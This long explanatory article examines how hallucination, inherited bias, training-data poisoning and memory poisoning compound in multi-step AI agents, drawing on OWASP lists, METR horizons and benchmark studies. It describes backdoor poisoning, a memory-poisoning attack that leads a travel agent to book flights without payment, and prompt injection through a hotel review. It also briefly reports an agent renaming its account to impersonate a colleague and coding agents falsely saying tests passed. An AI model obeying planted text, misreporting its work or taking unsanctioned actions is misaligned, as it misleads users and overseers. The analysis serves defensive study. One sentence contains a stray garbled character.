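# Hallucination, inherited bias and poisoning in AI agents: how the risks grow when a model acts over many steps

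## What an agent is, and the weaknesses it can carry

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a payment, and the software carries it out. The model then reads the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Agents are usually compared with a single-turn chatbot, which answers one question and takes no action.

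An agent runs on the same kind of model as a chatbot, so it starts with the same faults. Models state invented facts. They treat groups of people differently because of patterns in their training data. Outsiders can also corrupt the data a model learns from or, in an agent, the notes it keeps. An agent can spend money and delete files, which could make these faults more harmful, but it can also look things up and correct an earlier mistake. We therefore need evidence to tell whether the faults do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot.

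### One agent at work

OWASP's threat guide *Agentic AI* (2025) lists planning, memory and tool use as the core capabilities of an agent. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers. An imaginary booking agent shows how these capabilities fit together.

A user asks for a return flight to Lisbon from 12 to 15 May and a hotel near the conference centre, for under £700 in total. The software adds this request to the model's context, which is the text available to the model at a given moment. The context also holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any notes from earlier sessions. The model writes a plan to search for flights and hotels, add up the cost, book and confirm. Then it writes a tool call, which is a short structured text that names the flight-search tool and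 gives the dates and airports. The software, not the model, runs the search on the airline's system and adds the results to the context. The model then picks a fare and writes the next call.

When a long task fills the context, the software may use compaction, which replaces the context with a summary so that work can continue. After booking the trip, the agent reports to the user and saves a note that this user likes aisle seats and that the employer pays up to £150 a night. The note goes into persistent memory, which holds notes that an agent can read in later sessions. When the same user asks for a trip to Oslo in September, the software retrieves the note and the agent looks for an aisle seat without being asked.

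Researchers call the full record of an agent's steps on one task its trajectory. In larger systems, one agent might search while another makes payments. A handoff is the point where one model's output becomes another's input.

Problems can enter at several points along this route. Biased or poisoned training shapes the model before the user types anything. The model can hallucinate whenever it writes, including in the plan, the dates in a tool call, the summary and the stored note. Search results bring in text by strangers, some of which may be written to steer the agent. If a note stored in May is false, it causes harm months later, in September.

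### The weaknesses defined

A hallucination is output stated as fact that neither the world nor the material in front of the model supports. For example, the agent might tell the user that a free shuttle runs from the airport to the hotel when no shuttle exists and the hotel's page doesn't mention transport. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. The shuttle is extrinsic, and someone may have to ring the hotel to check it. If the agent reads a fare of £240 and records it as £204, the error is closer to intrinsic, and software can catch it by comparing the record with the search result.

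Inherited bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people, learned from its training data or from later training. For example, two users might send an agent the same request under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, and the agent might offer one of them hotels in cheaper districts. A single odd offer proves little, so testing for bias means looking for a consistent gap over many such pairs. Fact-checking the offers can miss this bias because every hotel may exist and every price may be right.

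Training-data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Someone might publish pages praising a fraudulent booking site, hoping that a developer collects them and the model later recommends the site. A more careful attacker would aim for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model learns in training but shows only when a certain trigger is present. The model might then recommend the site only to users who mention a particular airline. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* notes that a backdoor can leave the model's behaviour unchanged until the trigger appears, which makes it hard to find by testing.

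Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or harmful notes that affect later sessions. In an example from OWASP's threat guide, an attacker repeatedly reinforces a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent's memory lists charter flights as free. The agent then makes unauthorised bookings without validating payment.

### How memory poisoning differs from prompt injection

People often confuse memory poisoning with prompt injection, which is text in outside material that a model wrongly treats as an instruction in the current session. For example, a hotel review might contain a sentence aimed at booking software, and the agent might obey it as though the user had typed it. The two can overlap, because an injected instruction can put a false note into memory. The discussion of experiments on poisoned memory covers the other ways a false note can get there.

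Prompt injection and memory poisoning differ in how long the attack lasts. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's explainer, says an injection ends with the session, while poisoned memory can act days or weeks after it is written. The hostile review therefore works only in sessions where the agent reads it, so a user who books in Oslo, where the agent never opens the review, is safe from it. A false note has to be written to memory only once, after which it can affect any later session that retrieves it, even if the agent never sees the original page again.

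"One successful write" is a minimum and does not guarantee harm. The attacker in OWASP's travel example has to repeat the false rule. The agent must also retrieve the note at the right moment and behave differently because of it. These stages can be measured separately. The write rate is how often a planted memory is stored, the retrieval rate is how often a stored memory is retrieved, and the use rate is how often a retrieved memory changes behaviour. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of attempts that change behaviour. If the write rate is 80% and the other two are 50% each, 20% of attempts do so.

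Provenance, a record of where a piece of information came from, also matters. Without it, a note the user dictated and a note the agent copied from a stranger's web page can look identical later.

### Why models hallucinate

Language models learn in two main stages. Pretraining produces a base model that imitates the distribution of text in a very large collection, and post-training turns that model into a usable assistant. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech find a cause of hallucination in each stage.

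Their argument about pretraining starts from an easier task, which is to judge whether a given plausible statement is valid or an error. Any language model can serve as such a judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Set a threshold at one divided by the number of possible errors, count everything above it as valid and everything else as an error, and then test the judge on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. If the model judges badly, it will also generate badly:

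generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Both subtracted terms are usually small. The standard pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero, and the other term is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one.

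Birthdays also illustrate the inequality. No pattern links a name to a date, so a model that has not learned the date cannot work it out. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. For such arbitrary facts, a base model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once to estimate the probability of everything not yet seen.

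Missing facts are only one source of error. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Errors in the training text add to the problem, but the inequality holds even if the text has none.

Hallucination can still be avoided. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would imitate ordinary text poorly. The bound applies to base models, and post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain.

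On this account, scoring is largely why models often guess instead of admitting ignorance. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned to score well should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests software repair, so the same incentive applies to the kind of work people give agents.

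OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

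As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions of existing tests and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

The pretraining half of this account has stronger support than the scoring half, because the pretraining bound is a theorem. The scoring argument proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under the usual rules, and the SimpleQA figures fit it, but neither establishes how far hallucination would fall if the tests changed. A booking agent, unlike an exam candidate, can also search for the answer, so the habit of guessing matters most when the search returns nothing useful.

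### Four differences from a chatbot

An agent's outputs become its inputs. Once the invented shuttle is in the context, the next step can draw on it as readily as on the search results, and the agent may book a late flight because of it. OWASP uses the term "cascading hallucinations" for false information that an agent's memory, tools or other agents reinforce. In one example from its guide, an agent misreads a suspicious payment as legitimate, and other agents validate the mistake and act on it. The guide also lists reflection, in which an agent reviews its own earlier work, as a way errors can grow stronger. That seems right, but the same review might also find the error. Whether reflection strengthens or corrects errors overall depends partly on how the chances of each add up over repeated steps.

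An agent's outputs also become actions. When a chatbot gets a fare wrong, the user still has to decide whether to pay, but an agent may make the payment itself. In another of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker manipulates a booking system's tool call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of the one the customer wanted. An agent could make the same error without an attacker, by writing the wrong number into the call.

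An agent can also keep information between tasks, so a mistake from May can still affect its work in September, whereas a single-turn chatbot starts each question afresh. These mistakes can come from accidents as well as attacks. The agent might hallucinate that a hotel has a shuttle and store that as a fact. Or it might guess from a user's name that the user prefers budget hotels, save the guess, and later retrieve it as though the user had said so.

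Finally, fewer people read each step. A chatbot produces only an answer, so its user normally reads it. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip may read only the confirmation, because they delegated the task to avoid the forty steps before it. Developers can require human approval for risky actions, but OWASP warns that reviewers may not keep up with many agents, and that attackers can tire them with requests until they approve in a hurry. A long run of harmless requests could plausibly have a similar effect.

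All four are reasons to suspect that agents amplify these weaknesses, but they do not show how much, or whether the agent's chances to check its work offset the effect.

### How OWASP classes the risks

OWASP keeps two relevant lists. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on language models in general. A newer list for agentic applications dates from December 2025, and its codes begin with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) as something that "reshaped behaviour long after the initial interaction", and Cascading Failures (ASI08) as false signals that spread through automated pipelines with growing effect. It presents the ten entries as responses to real incidents, but while it names one for ASI06, an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, it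 names none for ASI08.

A failure is cascading if it spreads, whatever the original fault. *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, describes failures that can start with a hallucination, a false note in memory, or a prompt or tool result that an attacker has tampered with.

| Weakness | Closest entry in the language-model list | Its place in 2026 | Closest entry in the agentic list |
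|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Misinformation | 7th | Cascading Failures (ASI08), if it spreads |
| Inherited bias | Misinformation, as one cause | 7th | No entry of its own |
| Training-data poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning | 5th | No entry of its own |
| Memory poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning, in part | 5th | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) |
| Prompt injection | Prompt Injection | 1st | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |

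OWASP's categories don't match these weaknesses exactly. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* names hallucination as a major cause of misinformation and biased training data as another. But an agent that steers one group of customers to worse hotels may never state a falsehood, so "misinformation" captures only part of inherited bias. An earlier edition, OWASP's *LLM09*, put hallucination under "Overreliance", which focused on people trusting the output without checking it.

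OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, and an expert review board, with input to its agentic list. The list therefore records which risks informed people think are most important, which is useful for deciding what to defend against. However, none of these lists measure how often the problems occur, so they cannot show whether memory poisoning is common or rare.

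OWASP (2026) changed this for that year's language-model list by testing expert opinion against records of real incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a security company that quotes the project's founder, the team gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Expert opinion and the incident data differed sharply in places. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection, first on the list for the third year running, would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation was among the top threats by incident count and rose from ninth to seventh on the list.

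That rise is at least a hint that security specialists, whose work trains them to look for attackers, underrate failures that need no attacker. But incident counts are not rates either. They depend on what people notice and choose to report, and they leave out the number of tasks that models completed without incident, which is needed to compare an agent with a chatbot.

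## Why many steps can multiply an error or correct it

An agent that takes a hundred steps has many chances both to make mistakes and to notice them. Simple arithmetic shows how these effects trade off and which quantities determine the result.

### Success without recovery

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p whatever happened before, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of success is then pⁿ.

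An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps, the example that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce the problem. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right completes the 100-step task 90% of the time. A single-turn chatbot takes only one step, so its errors don't compound.

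The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. For a required success rate s, the longest task an agent can manage is

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

Raising the accuracy per step, p, from 99% to 99.9% raises H, the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error, from 69 to 693. On a test of single answers, that gain of 0.9 percentage points would look like almost no progress. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the formula to make this point, but also finds that real models' accuracy per step doesn't stay constant and that they sometimes correct their mistakes.

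### What recovery changes

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do any damage. Only the remaining mistakes count, so the chance of success becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

If the 99% agent repairs 90% of its mistakes, one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. The agent then completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time, as often as the 99.9% agent that never repairs anything. Over 1,000 steps, its success rate falls back to 37%. Repairing 90% of mistakes therefore lets the agent take on tasks ten times longer with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls as the number of steps grows.

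Checking can also introduce errors, because a reviewer may "correct" a step that was right. For the 99% agent, a review that repairs 90% of mistakes adds more mistakes than it removes if it also spoils more than about one in 110 correct steps. Even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit, because correct steps far outnumber mistakes.

The formula also assumes that repair is immediate, but an agent may notice an error many steps later. If each later step gives it a 5% chance of noticing, it will have found 64% of errors after 20 steps and 95% after 60. A long task therefore helps if the error can still be repaired. A booking agent that records the wrong date at step 10 can still check it against the user's request before buying a ticket. If it buys a non-refundable ticket at step 15, noticing the error at step 40 is of little use.

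Wang and colleagues model a run as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their illustration, which uses invented numbers, each step gives a clean run a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps, and half of those are still contaminated. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% of runs avoid failure and nearly all of those end clean. At these rates, repair comes before irreversible failure in five cases out of six. The example shows why it matters how an agent behaves after a mistake, as well as how often it makes one.

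### Errors come in clusters

In practice, an agent is more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake, so its errors are not independent. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time when the previous step was correct and 40.4% of the time when it was wrong. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

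Clustering leaves more runs free of mistakes, though the runs that do go wrong contain more of them. At the software rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong over the long term. If those errors were independent, a run of 28 steps, the average length in the software set, would have about a 25% chance of containing no mistakes. With clustering, the chance is about 42%.

Errors may cluster partly because some tasks are hard, as Wang and colleagues warn. A hard task produces many errors in the same run even if no error causes another. Experiments that insert errors into a model's history can separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of earlier errors.

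The chance of a mistake can also depend on how long the task is. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple sums in which each answer fed into the next. Each chain came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points.

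Much of this loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and set the second half as a new task, Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to the level of a short task. This suggests that breaking up a long job can restore accuracy, but only if the value at the break is verified, since the new task would otherwise start from any earlier mistake. The chains involved no tools or outside environment, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents.

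### Steps differ in importance

Many of an agent's steps could go wrong without affecting the result. If only 10 of 100 steps must be right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time, even if it never corrects an error. Other steps matter more than average because nobody can undo them.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Only two of the run's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Restoring an earlier version of the agent's notes would have reversed neither. The number of steps is a poor measure of the risk here, and a developer would learn more by counting the actions that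 have outside effects and cannot be undone.

### Self-checks miss what the first attempt missed

The 90% repair rate is the most optimistic assumption in the recovery example. Rahman and colleagues found that only 30.5% of runs solved the task after a first mistake. This share varied greatly with the type of work. Software engineering agents overlooked their own errors in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but solved only 19%, because fixes were harder to find and confirm in their environment.

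These rates apply to whole runs, so they fit a slightly different formula. If R is the share of runs with at least one mistake that still succeed, overall success is pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ)R. The 99% agent on a 100-step task would succeed about 82% of the time at the software rate and 49% at the computer-use rate, with the same accuracy per step. This is an illustration, because the agents in the two fields had different error rates. It also leaves out runs that decline gradually. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs.

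Stronger models do not necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had computer-use agents continue from their own failed runs without hints. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued between 21.7% and 23.7% of these runs, and no agent recovered from a planning error unaided. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of tasks from a clean start, so its failed runs were probably harder to rescue than those of a weaker model. The same effect may also explain a result that the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls counter-intuitive. In a comparison of three models, one with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its errors, while one with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%, though it still had far fewer errors left.

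Agents can修 repair errors more easily when they get a visible signal that something is wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered after the software rejected an action, but they struggled when they had to remember a detail or prepare for a later stage without a reminder. Similarly, an agent planning a trip might learn that an airport code is wrong if the airline's system rejects it, but it gets no error message when it writes an invented hotel shuttle into the itinerary.

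Sometimes an agent has evidence of an error and doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues had the model Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures help explain why recovery fails, but they can't show how often it succeeds because the sample included only failed runs.

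A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1%. If the second check is the same model reading the same text, it may miss the same errors, and the pair may still miss 10%. An agent is more likely to catch a mistake about the hotel's shuttle by reopening the hotel's page than by rereading its own itinerary.

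### Half-lives and time horizons

Testing these models on real tasks requires a measure of task length. The number of steps is a poor measure because a struggling agent takes more of them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore measures task difficulty and does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them automatically.

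Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's early results fit a constant hazard. A hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given that the agent has not failed yet. If the hazard is constant, success declines like the activity of a radioactive substance, and an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

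S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the pⁿ model with minutes of human work in place of steps. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents at the time recovered poorly from earlier mistakes.

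The measurements only roughly match a constant hazard. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard implies about three times. Human performance fits worse. People solved about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, but a constant hazard implies less than 1% at 12 hours. One explanation Ord offers is that people are better at correcting earlier failures.

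Later analyses found that agents' success also declines more slowly on long tasks than it would under a constant hazard. Zhao quotes Ord's revised view from 2026, that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". This might mean that an agent still on track after the first hour has found a sound approach, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve even if the hazard within each task were constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of ten hours and half have a half-life of one hour. An agent would then solve 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks, whereas extrapolating from the one-hour result with a single constant hazard would give only 4% at ten hours. Ord had raised the possibility of such a mixture in 2025, and Zhao proves that the curves METR fits cannot rule it out when they decline this slowly.

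Running the same task several times helps to show whether an agent fails by chance or because the task is too hard for it. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of a given length, two runs will both succeed 25% of the time. That figure rises to 50% if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Much of METR's data fits the second pattern. GPT-5 was tested on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is near its horizon. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

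Zhao used METR's repeated runs to allow for such differences between tasks and found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. In the older of two data sets, the hazard appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models. In the newer set, it appeared to rise for nine of ten models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. Even these apparent rises depend on the assumption that the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task, which was not true of the chains of sums. METR's scores record only whether each task succeeded, so they cannot show whether agents become less reliable as they work or long tasks are harder from the start.

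Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and then rises steadily. The risk added by an extra ten minutes of human work therefore depends on the length of the task, whereas a single half-life would require it to be constant.

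### The horizons of 2026

These doubts about the shape of the curve don't change the main trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the figure for the model released ten weeks earlier. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

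METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks, and the risk of failure is constant for each hour of task length, the models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR originally found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, which would put the latter at 7 to 10 hours. The 99% horizon may be the most relevant for an agent that handles payments, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring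 it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

Longer horizons show that errors don't inevitably accumulate until long tasks become impossible. Either the models make fewer mistakes or they repair more of them, and we can't tell which from horizon data alone. METR's 2025 paper gives some support to both explanations. Researchers who read transcripts of failed runs found that newer models reasoned better and were much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it.

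The gains are weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. We would expect this result under the recovery model when work lacks clear feedback, but training could also explain it, because developers can more easily train models on work that software can grade.

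Real work may also be messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times Google's. The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in these times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but change the doubling time by less than 10%. The trend is therefore a better guide than any single horizon to how far someone can trust an agent with a particular job.

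### A false note that lasts

Memory adds a kind of repetition that a task's length doesn't capture. Suppose an attacker's page has a 10% chance of planting a false note in an agent's persistent memory. The agent later runs ten sessions for which the note is relevant, and the note changes its behaviour in half of them. The expected number of affected sessions is

0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5

A one-off prompt injection with the same 10% chance of success affects 0.1 sessions on average. In this example, persistence multiplies the expected harm by five. This factor is the number of relevant later sessions times the chance that the note acts in each, which depends on the retrieval and use rates. With only two relevant sessions, the note would do no more harm than the injection.

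The average is 0.5 affected sessions per attack, but all of them come from the one attack in ten that plants the note, which then affects five sessions on average. The chance that at least one session goes wrong is still only about 10%, so persistence increases the harm from a successful attack but not the chance of success. A test that runs only one session after each attack would miss most of that added harm.

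The comparison also depends on how often the agent reads the hostile page. If it reads the page in all ten sessions, the injection affects one session on average, twice as many as the note. Memory gives an attacker the greatest advantage when the agent visits the page only once.

If there is a 20% chance after each session that someone finds and deletes the note, the expected number of affected sessions falls from 0.5 to about 0.22. But if the agent copies the note into new summaries, its content may persist after a user deletes the original. The rates used here are invented, and the experiments on poisoned memory provide measured ones.

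The effects of accidentally false notes, such as the one about the invented hotel shuttle, multiply in the same way, and so do the effects of useful notes. If an agent checks once and records that the hotel has no shuttle, it can avoid the mistake in every later session.

### Small disparities across several stages

Inherited bias can compound when an agent selects people in stages. Suppose an agent screens job applications, ranks those that remain and then chooses whom to invite to interview. If members of one group pass each stage at 0.9 times the rate of another group, the ratio of their overall success rates is

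0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb in US employment guidance, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Each stage here passes that test on its own, and the ratio after two stages is still 0.81, but after all three it falls to about 0.73, which fails. With pass rates of 50% and 45% at each stage, about 125 of 1,000 applicants from the favoured group would reach an interview, compared with 91 of 1,000 from the other.

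An audit of one stage would therefore understate the problem. An agent that runs the whole process can introduce the disparity at all three stages, rather than just once like a chatbot that makes a single recommendation. Human recruiters also select in stages, so the calculation doesn't show that an agent would be less fair than the process it replaces.

The disadvantage compounds only if it recurs among the people who reach each stage. If a later stage favours the group that an earlier one disadvantaged, the gaps offset each other. For example, ratios of 0.9 and 1.11 multiply to about 1. Across many stages, preferences with no consistent direction would tend to cancel out. Inherited bias is more worrying than random inconsistency because a model with a learned tendency may favour the same group each time.

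Bias doesn't compound either when the stages reuse the same judgement. If the agent scores each applicant once and everyone who passes the first cut also passes the others, the ratio stays at 0.9. A strict and fair later stage can also remove an earlier gap. Suppose the first screen requires 60 points from one group and 65 from the other, and the final decision requires 70 from everyone on the same score. The unequal screen then doesn't affect who is selected, because every applicant it treated unfairly scored below 65 and couldn't have passed the final cut.

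### Measurements that could refute the models

The step model predicts that success falls as a task gets longer and that better recovery slows the fall. Its simplest version, with a constant p, fails on Zhao's chains of sums. To test the step model on agents, researchers could give them short and long versions of a task that start identically and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. They could then plant errors at known steps and count how many the agent repairs, with and without error messages from the environment. If error messages made no difference, the explanation for the gap between software engineering and computer use would be wrong.

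None of this compares an agent with a chatbot. That comparison requires the same model to answer the same questions twice, once in a single turn and once with tools and time to check. If the agent's final answers contain fewer invented facts than the single-turn answers, the extra steps have corrected more errors than they added, even if the agent made many mistakes along the way.

Under the persistence model, the number of affected sessions grows in proportion to the number of relevant ones. If agents usually notice a false note after using it once or twice, the count will level off and memory will add less risk than the model predicts. Compounding in repeated selection can be tested by sending matched applications from two groups through every stage and recording the share of each group that remains after each one. If the ratio of those shares is still near 0.9 after three stages, that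 would show that the disparities are not compounding.

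## Experiments on hallucination in a single agent

An agent can hallucinate at any stage of its loop, as well as in its final answer. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on these errors and sorts them by the stage at which they arise. In the survey's account, an agent has only partial information about the world, so it works from a "belief state", a picture of the task that it updates after each step. A hallucination at any stage can add something false to that picture.

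### Five kinds of agent hallucination

Reasoning hallucinations are plans that look plausible but are flawed or unsupported. They can arise when the agent misunderstands the goal, for example if the booking agent takes "near the conference centre" to mean the city centre. They can also arise when the agent divides the task badly, by leaving out a necessary part, adding an irrelevant one or putting the parts in the wrong order, such as paying for a hotel before checking that any flight is available.

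Execution hallucinations arise when the agent turns its plan into an action. It might add a "refundable fares only" setting to a flight-search tool that has no such setting. Perception hallucinations occur when the agent misreads the result of an action, such as reading "payment pending" on the airline's screen as "payment confirmed". Memorisation hallucinations occur when the agent stores or recalls something false. For example, it may record the employer's limit of £150 a night as £250 in its notes.

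Communication hallucinations are false messages. Lin and colleagues mean messages between agents, but a coding agent makes much the same error when it tells its user that a test passed when it failed or never ran.

The survey's definition of hallucination is wider than the usual one because it includes "fictitious or erroneous operations" as well as false statements. A badly ordered plan, for example, could count as a hallucination even if it contains no false statement. This affects comparisons with chatbots, because a study that counts wrong actions as hallucinations will find more of them in agents simply because chatbots take no actions. Lin and colleagues also argue, based on how agents work, that agents' hallucinations spread further and do more damage than a chatbot's.

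### Finding the step where an error began

Fixing an agent's wrong answer requires knowing which step went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find that step. In its opening example, an agent's first step mixes up the regions that a question labels X, Y and Z. The agent then passes the wrong regions to a Python tool and ends with a wrong answer, so someone who checked only the tool's calculation would miss the cause.

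Liu and colleagues define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. Let y be the answer the agent gave, y* the right answer, and y(t) the answer it would have reached if someone had corrected step t and let it continue. The responsible step is then

t* = the smallest t for which y ≠ y* and y(t) = y*

A later step that only passes on the mistake is therefore not to blame.

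The researchers collected 693 trajectories averaging 7.6 steps, and 443 of them contain a hallucination. The trajectories came from seven agent frameworks (the software that runs the loop around a model). Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The questions covered world knowledge, science, mathematics, general assistance and tool use.

Ten graduate annotators labelled the trajectories, with reference solutions drafted by two models to help them. They sorted the hallucinations into five categories with 14 sub-categories, which do not line up exactly with the survey's five types:

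- Planning has two sub-categories, for introducing false facts and for setting subgoals that don't fit the task.
- Retrieval has three, for poor search queries, factually wrong search results and summaries that misrepresent what the agent found.
- Reasoning has four, for factual, mathematical, scientific and general errors.
- Tool use also has four, for omitting a necessary call, giving a tool the wrong details, making calls that conflict with each other and calling a tool that isn't needed.
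- Human interaction has only one, for false information that comes from the user.

The annotators could see the right answer. Before discussing their differences, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a trajectory contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible.

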